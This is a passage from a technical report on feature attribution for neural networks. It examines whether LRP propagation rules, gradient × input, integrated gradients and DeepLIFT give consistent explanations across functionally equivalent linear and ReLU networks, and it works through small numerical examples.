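The definition has some independent support. It matches leave-one-out scores. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also starts from general conditions on attribution methods and derives wᵢxᵢ as the attribution of a linear model at a particular input. But under the same named conditions, the paper also recovers the plain weight wᵢ as an attribution for the model as a whole. So the derivation shows that wᵢxᵢ is a principled choice but leaves open whether it is the only one.

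The argument excludes some methods, such as splitting each hidden contribution equally among a unit's inputs. But it can't show that the ratio rule is best, because gradient × input, leave-one-out scores and integrated gradients with a zero baseline also give γᵢxᵢ on linear networks. These methods differ only on nonlinear networks.

### Signal and distractor

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, reject the premise that the terms of a sum explain it. They argue that LRP doesn't give the correct explanation even for a linear model, and they base this argument on how the data were generated.

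In the example from Kindermans and colleagues, a model has to recover y from two measurements, x₁ = y + ε and x₂ = ε, where ε is random noise independent of y. The weights (1, −1) recover y exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = y. They call the part of the input that carries information about y the signal, and the rest the distractor. Here the signal is (y, 0) and the distractor is (ε, ε).

If y = 1 and ε = 3, the input is (4, 3) and the ratio rule gives contributions of 4 and −3. Kindermans and colleagues hold that the correct attribution multiplies the weights by the signal alone, which gives 1 and 0. The difference, (3, −3), comes from the distractor. Its two parts cancel when the model adds up the contributions, but remain in the attribution, which lists the contributions separately. They think this is why LRP heat maps look noisy.

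*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses a classifier with the same structure and notes that a model given only x₂ could do no better than chance. An input like x₂ that improves a prediction without being predictive on its own is called a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes the same problem with reading the weights (1, −1) as importance, because they suggest that the two inputs matter equally.

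In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may correct for age, and age then gets a non-zero attribution. A doctor could conclude that age is linked to the disease, or might distrust a model that is working well. Haufe and colleagues propose that a non-zero attribution should indicate a statistical association with the target. LRP fails this requirement, and switching to gradients, integrated gradients or LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, would not help because they fail it too.

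One reply is that the two sides are answering different questions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that an attribution can describe a particular model or the relationships in the data, and that the right choice depends on how the attribution will be used. The paper compares two versions of the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. The interventional version breaks the correlations between inputs. For a linear model, it assigns input xᵢ the value βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the input's weight and μᵢ is its average. The observational version keeps the correlations and spreads credit among related inputs.

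Chen and colleagues tested both versions on two tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set them to their averages one at a time. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. For the other task, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients, and the observational ranking found more of the 40. The observational version can give credit to an input that the model doesn't use. In a model that predicted deaths from health survey data, it credited body mass index, which the model had no access to.

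Landecker's question is about the model. In the example of Kindermans and colleagues, the model subtracts 3 because of x₂. If we set x₂ to zero and leave x₁ alone, the output rises from 1 to 4. If the noise itself changed, both x₁ and x₂ would change and the output would stay at 1. The contributions of 4 and −3 correctly give the effect of changing x₁ or x₂ alone, but they don't measure the effect of changing the noise.

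The objection also conflicts with implementation invariance, at least if equivalence means having the same function. Haufe and colleagues note that the same weights need a completely different interpretation when the inputs are independent, because the model is then combining separate pieces of evidence. An attribution that reflects this difference must depend on the data as well as the function. One could still ask for equivalent networks to agree on the same data, but the remedy Kindermans and colleagues propose does not provide this agreement.

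Their method, PatternAttribution, estimates the signal separately for each unit, from the covariance between the unit's inputs and its value. In the backward pass, it replaces each weight by the weight times that estimate. For the single-layer model x₁ − x₂, it gives the desired (y, 0). The same function can be written with two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 2x₂, so that y = h₁ − h₂. If y and ε are independent and have equal variance, PatternAttribution assigns all of y to h₁, because h₂ contains only noise. The covariances of h₁ = y + 2ε with x₁ and x₂ are in the ratio 3 to 2, so the inputs receive 0.6y and 0.4y. This calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that a rule can give the intended answer for one linear layer but not when that layer is split in two. Theorem 3 rules out this failure for the ratio rule.

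Still, the objection weakens one use Landecker makes of his method. When his heat maps showed contributions from the background of a photograph, he took this as a sign that the classifier had learned accidental cues. Haufe and colleagues list lighting and weather among the possible suppressors in images. A network may use background pixels to correct for the lighting on the object, and those pixels would then receive contributions without being evidence for either class. We need to look at the data to tell the two cases apart.

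### Shifted inputs

Another objection is that an input's contribution depends on the zero point of its scale. Suppose a network computes 2t from a temperature t in degrees Celsius. A network that takes kelvins must compute 2T − 546.3 to give the same score. At 10 °C, or 283.15 K, both output 20. The temperature contributes 20 in the Celsius network and 566.3 in the kelvin network, where the bias contributes −546.3.

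Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) present the general case in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They add a constant vector m to every input and change the first layer's bias from b to b − w·m, where w·m is the weighted sum of the shifts. Every hidden value, output and gradient stays the same. They argue that the attribution should stay the same too, and call this requirement input invariance. Gradient × input fails it because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted inputs.

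Kindermans and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both were 98.3% accurate. The gradients were identical, but gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero each produced different heat maps for the two versions. Starting from a drawing of a cat, they then found a shift that made the gradient × input heat map for a digit show the cat, while limiting the shift so that the digit remained visible in the input.

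This does not contradict the agreement between equivalent linear networks, because the shifted networks are not functionally equivalent. Given the same number, 10, the Celsius network outputs 20 and the kelvin network outputs −526.3. Their outputs agree only when the Celsius input is converted to kelvin for the second network. Kindermans and colleagues therefore propose input invariance as a further requirement, alongside implementation invariance.

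It does show that the contribution γᵢxᵢ implicitly uses a baseline of zero, which may be arbitrary. We can fix this by choosing a baseline r and using γᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) instead. If the baseline is the freezing point of water, which is 0 in one network and 273.15 in the other, the temperature contributes 20 in both. Equivalent linear networks have the same γᵢ, so they still agree under any shared baseline.

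The baseline has to shift with the data. Kindermans and colleagues found that integrated gradients passed the test when the baseline was an image filled with the darkest pixel value, since that value shifts too. But the method failed when they added a checkerboard pattern, because a uniform baseline can't shift by different amounts at different pixels. The average of each input, which Chen and colleagues' formula uses, shifts with the data under any constant shift. Kindermans and colleagues accept that normalising the data would protect many methods against the shifts they tried, but point out that other transformations could still cause problems.

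Moving the baseline does not solve the problem of distractors. If y and ε both average zero, the contributions measured from the average are still 4 and −3.

### Why there is no theorem for additive networks

Landecker wanted to extend Theorem 3 to all additive networks, but writes that the "problem is not a lack of proof, but rather a lack of theorem statement."

The theorem requires a collapsed form with a known explanation, which additive networks usually don't have. For example, one unit can compute x₁ + x₂ and the next can square it. Each unit is additive, but the result is x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², and the middle term depends on both inputs. The definition of contributions therefore doesn't apply to the collapsed function, so there is nothing to compare the propagated contributions with.

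The cancellation also fails when a unit U passes through a nonlinear function f, because the unit's contribution is then proportional to f(U) while the shares of its inputs still have U in the denominator. This leaves a factor of f(U)/U, which varies with the input, in place of the fixed weight in a linear network.

The weaker claim that any two equivalent additive networks give their inputs the same contributions does not require a known answer, but it is false in general.

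Landecker left the additive case to future work and ran experiments instead. He trained a network of weighted sums and maximum units on 40 noisy images, half containing a ∨ and half a ∧, so only the shape could separate the classes. In a test image containing both, along with other shapes, propagation gave positive contributions to the ∨, negative ones to the ∧, and none elsewhere. This avoids the paradox in a different way, because we can tell from the design of the images what the network must have learned, but it works only for a task simple enough to have one solution.

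## Propagation rules that disagree on equivalent linear networks

Landecker's theorem covers only the ratio rule, but people who use LRP on image classifiers often replace that rule in most layers, usually with the ε, γ or z+ rule. None of these three rules reliably gives matching attributions for equivalent linear networks.

### Three changes to the ratio rule

Each replacement keeps the layer-by-layer backward pass and changes only how a unit divides its contribution. Let zᵢₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ be the summand of input i in unit k, let zₖ be the sum of unit k's summands, and let Rₖ be its contribution. The ratio rule passes Rₖ × zᵢₖ / zₖ to input i. The others pass:

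- ε rule: Rₖ × zᵢₖ / (zₖ + ε). The constant ε takes the sign of zₖ, so it always moves the denominator away from zero.
- γ rule: Rₖ × aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) / Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺). Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so γ = 1 doubles the positive weights.
- z+ rule: Rₖ × zᵢₖ⁺ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁺. Only positive summands count.

Setting ε or γ to zero gives the ratio rule. As γ grows, the γ rule approaches the z+ rule if no aᵢ is negative. The shares add up to 1 under the γ and z+ rules. Under the ε rule they add up to less than 1, so every unit loses some of its contribution.

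### The rules on a two-layer network

The calculations on small networks in this section are this report's own. They use the earlier network F, which computes x₁ + x₂ using h₁ = x₁ + 3x₂, h₂ = x₂ and y = h₁ − 2h₂. At the input (2, 1), h₁ is 5, h₂ is 1 and y is 3.

In a single layer that computes x₁ + x₂, the summands are 2 and 1. Both are positive, so the z+ rule gives the same contributions as the ratio rule, 2 and 1. With γ = 1, the summands double to 4 and 2, and the contributions are 3 × 4/6 = 2 and 3 × 2/6 = 1. With ε = 1, the denominator is 4 instead of 3, so the contributions are 3 × 2/4 = 1.5 and 3 × 1/4 = 0.75.

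In network F, the amounts passed back along each connection are:

| Connection | Ratio rule | ε = 1 | γ = 1 | z+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁→y | 5 | 3 × 5/4 = 3.75 | 3 × 10/8 = 3.75 | 3 × 5/5 = 3 |
| h₂→y | −2 | 3 × (−2)/4 = −1.5 | 3 × (−2)/8 = −0.75 | 0 |
| x₁→h₁ | 2 | 3.75 × 2/6 = 1.25 | 3.75 × 4/10 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 |
| x₂→h₁ | 3 | 3.75 × 3/6 = 1.875 | 3.75 × 6/10 = 2.25 | 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 |
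| x₂→h₂ | −2 | −1.5 × 1/2 = −0.75 | −0.75 × 2/2 = −0.75 | 0 |

Adding the two amounts for x₂ gives its contribution. The next table compares the results with those for the single layer and for network G, the other two-layer form of x₁ + x₂. In network G, k₁ = 2x₁, k₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = k₁ − k₂.

| Rule | Single layer: x₁, x₂ | Network F: x₁, x₂ | Network G: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
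| ε = 1 | 1.5, 0.75 | 1.25, 1.125 | 1.65, 0.375 |
| γ = 1 | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.86, 0.14 |
| z+ | 2, 1 | 1.2, 1.8 | 3, 0 |

Under the z+ rule, x₂ is the less important input in the single layer, the more important one in F, and irrelevant in G, although the contributions add up to 3 in all three networks.

These networks are linear, whereas people normally use the γ and z+ rules on networks with ReLUs. Adding a ReLU after each hidden unit would not change any number in the tables, because all the hidden values at (2, 1) are positive.

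### Why the hidden values no longer cancel

Under the ratio rule, h₁ receives 5, which cancels the 5 in its denominator. The z+ rule instead assigns the entire output of 3 to h₁ and nothing to h₂. The denominator is still 5, so x₁ gets 2 × 3/5 = 1.2. The rule also drops the path through h₂, which should have subtracted 2 from x₂'s contribution.

The γ rule has the same effect, but more gradually. In F, the contribution of x₁ is 6(1 + γ) / (3 + 5γ), which falls from 2 at γ = 0 toward 1.2 as γ grows, and x₂ contributes the rest of the total of 3. At γ = 0.25, a common setting, the contributions are about 1.76 and 1.24. They are equal at γ = 1, and x₂ has the larger contribution for any greater γ.

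Both rules agree with the ratio rule when a network has no negative summands, because the z+ rule then discards nothing and the γ rule multiplies every summand by the same factor. The theorem therefore applies to both rules on such networks. Their explanations of equivalent networks can disagree when summands of opposite sign partly cancel, as 5 and −2 do in F.

The ε rule has no such exception. It multiplies the amount on each path by z/(z + ε) for every unit on the path. In F, paths through h₁ keep 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/8 of their amount, while the path through h₂ keeps 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The negative path of x₂ therefore shrinks more than its positive path, and if ε is above 5/3, x₂ ranks above x₁. Even adding a unit that only copies a value changes the result. With ε = 1, the rule gives x a contribution of 0.5 in the network y = x at x = 1, but inserting one copying unit reduces this to 0.25.

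In practice ε can be small, which makes the disagreement small at most inputs. With ε = 0.01, F gives about 1.99 and 1.01 at (2, 1), while the single layer gives 1.99 and 1.00. But a small ε doesn't help where a hidden unit is close to zero. At (3, −1), h₁ is exactly 0 and passes nothing back, so F gives 0 and 1.97, while the single layer gives 2.99 and −1.00. Reducing ε narrows the region where this happens but never removes it, and ε was added to the ratio rule to handle inputs in that region.

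### Moving attribution to disconnected parts of an image

The image classifier mentioned earlier, with two added units that cancel, is a much larger example. Rao, Böhle and Schiele describe it in an appendix to *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. The classifier is VGG19, trained on ImageNet photographs and used in a setting they call DiFull. The input is a two-by-two grid of photographs, each with its own classification head (the final layers that turn image features into class scores). Each head's weights to the other three photographs are zero.

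Rao and colleagues inserted the extra linear layer between the image features and the first layer of the head. If that first layer has k units, the new layer has k units that carry the original signal and two more, one holding the sum of the disconnected photographs' features and the other holding the negative of that sum.

Under the z+ rule, the unit with the positive sum receives most of the contribution, and its negative counterpart receives none. The positive unit connects only to the disconnected photographs, so nearly all the attribution goes to them. Rao and colleagues show this with heat maps from before and after the change but give no percentage. Under the ratio rule, the two extra units would receive equal and opposite contributions, which would cancel at every pixel.

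Before the change, LRP localised almost perfectly in this setting, placing no attribution on the disconnected photographs. That result therefore depended on how Rao and colleagues had written the network, as well as on the rule. Training is unlikely to produce two units that cancel exactly, so the construction doesn't show that ordinary heat maps are this wrong. But network F shows that even partial cancellation can distort an attribution.

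### Why people use these rules

One reason is numerical stability, since the ε rule puts a floor under the denominator.

The other reason is noise. In a deep ReLU network, the gradient can change erratically from one input to the next, which is called gradient shattering. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* argues that gradient-based methods therefore produce noisy explanations and that LRP avoids the problem. Where the ratio rule gives the same result as gradient × input, it is just as noisy, so the claim depends on LRP's other rules.

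Rao and colleagues measured how much the choice of rule matters. They used grids of four photographs from different classes, this time without disconnecting them, and recorded what share of the positive attribution for a class fell on that class's photograph. An even spread would score 0.25. They tested VGG19 and the deeper ResNet152, using the ε rule in the fully connected layers, where each unit takes input from the whole previous layer, and the γ rule in most of the convolutional layers, where each unit takes input from a small patch. The heat maps localised poorly at the pixel level when γ was 0.01 or below, but well at higher values and with the z+ rule. LRP with the z+ rule beat every other method tested, including integrated gradients and gradient × input.

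This is good evidence that the rules produce tidier maps, but weaker evidence that the maps are faithful. As Rao and colleagues note, the score counts only positive attribution, which favours a rule that passes back only positive shares. They think such a rule works because, when it ignores negative summands in the middle of a network, the signs it assigned near the output are preserved down to the pixels. The final layers already separate the four photographs well, so the pixel map does too, but it leaves out the negative contributions in between.

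Deletion tests give the rules more support. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, ran such a test on three trained classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They blurred the 30 patches with the highest attribution one at a time and measured how far the prediction fell. Several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. So did guided backpropagation, which backpropagates the gradient but sets negative values to zero along the way.

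### Explanations that ignore the later layers

An attribution method can also fail by giving the same explanation to networks that compute different functions. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the z+ rule does this because it assigns no negative shares.

The shares in one layer form a matrix, and propagating contributions through several layers multiplies these matrices together. Under the z+ rule, no entry is negative. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of a long sequence of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the propagated contributions have the same pattern whatever the starting contributions are, and only their overall scale can vary.

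Suppose, for example, that every layer has two units, and each unit passes 3/4 of its contribution to the unit directly below it and 1/4 to the other. If the left output unit starts with a contribution of 1 and the right one with 0, the contributions are (0.75, 0.25) one layer down, (0.625, 0.375) after two layers, and about (0.5005, 0.4995) after ten. Starting with the right unit instead swaps the two values in each pair, so after ten layers the two explanations are almost the same.

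With shares of 3/2 and −1/2, which also add up to 1, the contributions become (1.5, −0.5) and then (2.5, −1.5). The difference between the two contributions doubles at every layer instead of halving. Negative shares therefore preserve information about the output, but they can produce the large opposing values that make a heat map look noisy.

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 images per network, using a small six-layer classifier, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They ran three kinds of test:

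- A different class: they compared the heat map for the correct class with one for a random class. For the methods that their theory predicts will converge, the structural similarity of the two maps was very close to 1, the value for identical images. For the others it was between 0.4 and 0.8.
- Random weights: they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The converging methods gave similar heat maps even after some of the convolutional layers had random weights.
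- Random contributions: they kept the network intact, put two unrelated random vectors in place of the contributions at a late layer, and propagated both back. Under the z+ rule in the six-layer network, the resulting vectors had a median cosine similarity above 0.999999, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

In one VGG-16 example, Sixt and colleagues explained the scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture, and the two heat maps were nearly identical. Neither the ratio rule nor DeepLift converged in these tests. DeepLift lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When the researchers removed that mixing, DeepLift converged as well, which supports their explanation of the cause.

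A common compromise is to use the ratio rule in the last, fully connected layers and a z+-type rule in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16 this made the heat maps respond to the later layers again, but mostly whole areas brightened or dimmed while the fine detail stayed the same. In ResNet-50 it didn't solve the problem. Giving more weight to negative summands reduced the convergence but brought back the noise.

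Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the failure partly because the standard test images contain one main object. If an image contains only a cat, a map that highlights the cat looks right whatever class it is supposed to explain.

Together with the appendix by Rao and colleagues, these results show that the z+ rule can give very different explanations to networks with the same function, and nearly the same explanation to networks with different functions. The second failure matters when interpreting agreement between explanations, because a rule that always highlighted a picture's outlines would agree across equivalent networks without explaining any of them.

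*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the maps differently. It accepts that modified backpropagation (BP) methods often produce nearly the same map after the network's weights are scrambled. It criticises earlier theories for describing known behaviours without predicting new ones, and proposes that these attributions represent the input information the network uses in its decision rather than scores for the inputs.

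If that is right, a z+ heat map may still be useful, for instance for noticing that a classifier relies on a watermark, but its numbers are not contributions, and 1.2 and 1.8 shouldn't be read as shares of 3. The proposal also doesn't easily fit the disconnected photographs. The modified VGG19 processes information from them only to cancel it, so whether the network "uses" that information depends on whether the word refers to the steps of its computation or to the function it computes.

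### The defenders' reply

Binder and colleagues, several of whom also developed LRP, reject using random weights to rank explanation methods. They point out that noisy methods have an advantage in such a test. Two maps of pure noise have almost no structural similarity, so a method that ignored the network and drew random pixels would score very well. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which may be why gradient-based methods do well.

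They also argue that an explanation should stay partly the same when only the later layers change. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no later layer can make it relevant. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to remain strong. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every activation in another group of the same size, then by their formula the smaller activations have only about a 3% chance of outweighing the larger ones under random weights. In networks such as ResNet, skip connections carry signals around a layer, so randomising that layer can leave the class scores largely unchanged, and a faithful explanation should then change little too.

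These are sound objections to ranking methods by how much their maps change, but they have less force against the rest of the evidence from Sixt and colleagues, who used no random weights when they compared the cat and spaniel maps or propagated random contributions through a trained network. Two classes may well share their irrelevant regions, but this doesn't explain why the rest of the two maps are practically identical. Binder and colleagues themselves accept that changing a model's parameters and predictions should change the explanation, and would keep the randomisation test as a pass-or-fail check.

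Their deletion results are also questionable, since they admit that a partly blurred photograph is an implausible input. Sixt and colleagues cite a stricter test that removes the highest-ranked pixels and then retrains the network. In that test, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly, both worse than a random ranking.

Samek and colleagues argue more broadly that some dependence on the network's structure is an acceptable drawback of explanations that are robust and quick to compute. Another drawback is that someone has to design the backward pass to suit each type of layer. For the ε, γ and z+ rules, the dependence on structure includes the disagreements between the single layer, F and G. This is a more serious drawback than it may seem, because they also define the correct explanation of a linear model as its summands. By that definition, the explanation of x₁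 + x₂ at (2, 1) is (2, 1), which the z+ rule fails to give in either two-layer network.

Practitioners also often choose the rule for a layer by its position. In one experiment, Binder and colleagues lowered γ from 1 to 0.01 over the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and used the ratio rule in the fully connected layers. This schedule has no obvious counterpart in an equivalent network with more layers, or with its layers merged, so we can't always hold the settings fixed when we compare the two networks.

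*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists modified propagation rules among the hidden choices that can make an attribution method fail a sanity check, and bases its reporting recommendations on that list. Researchers who use these rules need to report the rule, its constants and the exact form of the network they applied it to, including whether they merged any batch normalisation layers (which rescale signals between other layers) into neighbouring layers.

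## Networks with ReLU and maximum units

Most networks that people want to explain are nonlinear, but many are piecewise linear. A network of weighted sums, ReLUs and maximum units computes one weighted sum plus a constant as long as each ReLU's input keeps the same sign and the same input to each maximum unit stays the largest. We can therefore apply Landecker's linear theorem separately to each region of network inputs where these signs and largest inputs don't change.

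### One region at a time

Consider a small network with two ReLUs:

u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), v = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = 2u − 3v.

At (3, 1), u is on and v is off. At (1, 2), both are on. Each pattern gives a different formula for y:

| Input | y | Units that are on | Formula in this region | Contributions: x₁, x₂, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 6 | u | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | 6, 2, −2 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | u and v | 5x₁ − x₂ − 2 | 5, −2, −2 |

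The contributions in the table are the terms of the regional formula. The ratio rule produces them without using that formula, provided that the denominator includes biases. At (1, 2), u is 2 and v is 1, so they contribute 4 and −3 to y. The sum inside u is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so its 4 divides into 2 for x₁, 4 for x₂ and −2 for the bias. The sum inside v is 2 − 1 = 1, so its −3 divides into 3 for x₁ and −6 for x₂. The totals are 5 for x₁, −2 for x₂ and −2 for the bias.

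The same thing happens in any network of this kind. At an input where no ReLU receives exactly zero and no maximum unit has a tie, we can replace each ReLU by a weight of 1 if it is on or 0 if it is off, and each maximum unit by a weight of 1 on its winner and 0 on its other inputs. The new network is linear apart from its biases, and every unit has the same value as before. Propagation also gives the same result. A ReLU that is on passes back everything it receives, and one that is off outputs 0, so it contributes nothing to its parents and has nothing to pass back. The contribution of xᵢ is therefore γᵢxᵢ, where γᵢ is the coefficient of xᵢ in the regional formula. Since γᵢ is also the derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ, the ratio rule gives the same contributions as gradient × input.

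Ancona and colleagues reach this result differently. An ordinary derivative multiplies the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along each path from an input to the output, then adds the products. They prove by induction that the ratio rule does the same, except that it replaces each slope f′(z) with the ratio f(z)/z. For a ReLU, this ratio is z/z = 1 when z is positive and 0/z = 0 when z is negative, the same as the slope. They conclude in Proposition 3 that LRP equals gradient × input when a network's only nonlinear functions are ReLUs.

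The proof puts the bias in the denominator and assumes that the stabilising constant ε is small enough to ignore. The proposition therefore does not cover the γ and z+ rules, or the convention that omits biases. At z = 0 the ratio is 0/0 and the ReLU has no derivative, although Ancona and colleagues write that the slope and the ratio match for all inputs.

### Why equivalent networks agree

Suppose F and G compute the same function, and neither has a zero or a tie at a given input. Their regions may have different shapes because their units are different, but both regions contain a small neighbourhood of the input. Inside it, each network is a weighted sum plus a constant. Since the two formulas agree throughout the neighbourhood, they must have the same coefficients and the same constant. So each input feature has the same contribution in F as in G, and the total contribution of the biases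 is also the same.

A maximum can be built from a ReLU, which gives a simple test:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At (5, 3), a maximum unit assigns its whole output of 5 to x₁. In the ReLU version, x₂ gets 3 from its direct connection, and the ReLU gets 2. The ReLU passes on its 2 as 5 to x₁ and −3 to x₂, so the totals are again 5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The z+ rule also gives 5 and 0 for the maximum unit, but 2 and 3 for the ReLU version.

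This substantially extends the linear theorem, but one reason for trusting the answer no longer holds. In a linear network, an input's contribution equals the drop in the output when we set that input to zero. In a ReLU network, setting an input to zero can move the point into another region. In the network y = 2u − 3v at (1, 2), x₂ contributes −2, which suggests that it lowers the output, but setting x₂ to zero turns off both ReLUs and reduces the output from 1 to 0.

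Ancona and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Five methods, including gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients, match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the model is linear. They also tested trained networks by removing 100 random groups of inputs of each size. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods predicted even the sign of the effect poorly. Equivalent ReLU networks thus receive the same contributions, but these describe how the function behaves near the input and may be a poor guide to the effect of removing an input.

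### Switching points and ties

An input is a switching point of a network if some ReLU receives zero or some maximum unit has a tie for its largest input. Switching points matter here because equivalent networks can have different ones. For example, one network can compute x₁ − x₂ as a single weighted sum, and another can compute it as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At (1, 1), the weighted sum gives contributions of 1 and −1. In the second network, both ReLUs receive zero, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the backward pass needs a convention for which slope to use.

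| Slope used at zero | Contributions of x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1/2 | 1, −1 |
| 1 | 2, −2 |

Software usually sets the slope to 0, which makes both contributions 0. A slope of 1/2 gives the right answer here, but not for every equivalent network. Applying a second ReLU to the output of the first doesn't change the network's output, since the first ReLU's output is never negative. But the slope through the pair is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the contributions become 0.75 and −0.75. No fixed slope s works for both networks, because the original requires 2s = 1 and the modified one requires s² + s = 1.

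For these networks, contributions at nearby inputs can resolve the disagreement at (1, 1). Wherever x₁ and x₂ differ, all of the versions give contributions of x₁ and −x₂, which approach 1 and −1 as the inputs approach (1, 1). This works because the function has no kink at (1, 1), even though some of the networks' units do. If the function itself has a kink, the contributions at nearby inputs don't approach a single limit. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂), they approach (1, −1) from one side and (0, 0) from the other, and the function has no gradient at (1, 1).

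Ties can also make explanations differ between equivalent networks. If p inputs share the largest value, Landecker gives each of them 1/p of the maximum unit's contribution. When a, b and c are equal, each therefore gets 1/3 from the single unit max(a, b, c). The nested version max(max(a, b), c) has a two-way tie at the outer unit, so c gets 1/2 and the inner unit gets 1/2, which is split into 1/4 for a and 1/4 for b.

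In image networks, for example, a maximum over a 4 × 4 block of values equals two successive layers of maxima over 2 × 2 blocks. If three values in the large block tie for the maximum, and two of them are in the same small block, the two designs divide the credit differently. Giving all the credit to the first tied input would make the designs agree if the order stays the same, but reordering the inputs could then change which one gets the credit.

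A tie or a zero that persists throughout a neighbourhood is harmless, because the tied values have the same gradient there, and a value that stays at zero has a gradient of zero. For example, the unit max(x₁, x₁) has a tie at every input, but x₁ gets the full amount however we divide it. Ties and zeros cause problems only on the thin boundaries between regions. Landecker reports that p is almost always 1 in practice, although exact ties should be more common in images with large areas of identical pixels.

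### Jumps, saturation and DeepLIFT

The contributions can also change abruptly as an input crosses a boundary. For ReLU(x − 10), the output at x = 9.9 is 0 and x contributes nothing. At x = 10.1 the output is only 0.1, but x contributes 10.1 and the bias contributes −10. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use this example against gradient × input in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Equivalent networks still agree, since their contributions all jump in the same way, but it is strange for the explanation to change so much when the output has barely changed.

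Their other example concerns saturation, where raising the inputs further doesn't change the output. Let y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1), the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. The gradient is zero, so both inputs get a contribution of 0 and the output bias gets the full 1, even though y would be 0 if both inputs were 0.

Saturation is common in at least one large trained network. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* describes a test on an image classifier, also called Inception, that brightened 30 random photographs from black to their actual level. For most photographs, the score of the top class levelled off by about a fifth of full brightness. The scores also levelled off when measured before the last step, which converts them to probabilities. At full brightness, the slope of the score against brightness equals the sum of gradient × input over all pixels, so if the curve is flat there, the pixels'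 contributions add up to nearly zero. In a network of weighted sums, ReLUs and maximum units, the ratio rule would then leave almost the entire score with the biases.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to avoid both problems. It explains the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at a baseline. We run the network on both and record how much each unit changes, then calculate a multiplier for each connection:

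- For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight.
- For a nonlinear function of one input, y = f(z), the multiplier is Δy/Δz, where Δ means the change from the baseline. This is the Rescale rule.

As with derivatives, we multiply the multipliers along each path and add the products to get an input's total multiplier. The input's contribution is this total times its change from the baseline. The contributions add up to the change in the output, and biases contribute nothing because they are the same in both runs. When Δz is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the derivative as the multiplier.

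With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT handles both examples better. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, the value entering the ReLU rises by 10.1 and its output rises by 0.1, so x contributes 0.1. In the saturated network, the value entering the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output goes from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1/2. Each input then contributes 1 × (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 0.5.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and integrated gradients are identical for a single layer. In that case, the value entering a nonlinear function changes at a constant rate along the line from the baseline to the input, so the function's average slope is exactly Δy/Δz. In a deeper network, a hidden value can rise and fall along the line. Δy/Δz depends only on the endpoints, so it can differ from the average slope. Ancona and colleagues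 found that the two methods were still highly correlated in networks without multiplicative units, which makes DeepLIFT a useful approximation of integrated gradients, but implementation invariance requires exact agreement.

A network can compute min(x₁, x₂) by subtracting ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from x₁. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule then gives all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues, who designed DeepLIFT, think this hides the other input's role, and they propose a second rule, RevealCancel, that treats positive and negative changes separately. Integrated gradients also gives all the credit to the smaller input, whereas the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. Even if each of these methods were consistent across equivalent networks, they could still divide the credit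 for a minimum or a maximum differently.

### The counterexample to implementation invariance

The two equivalent networks from Sundararajan and colleagues, described earlier, show how much depends on the details of a method:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

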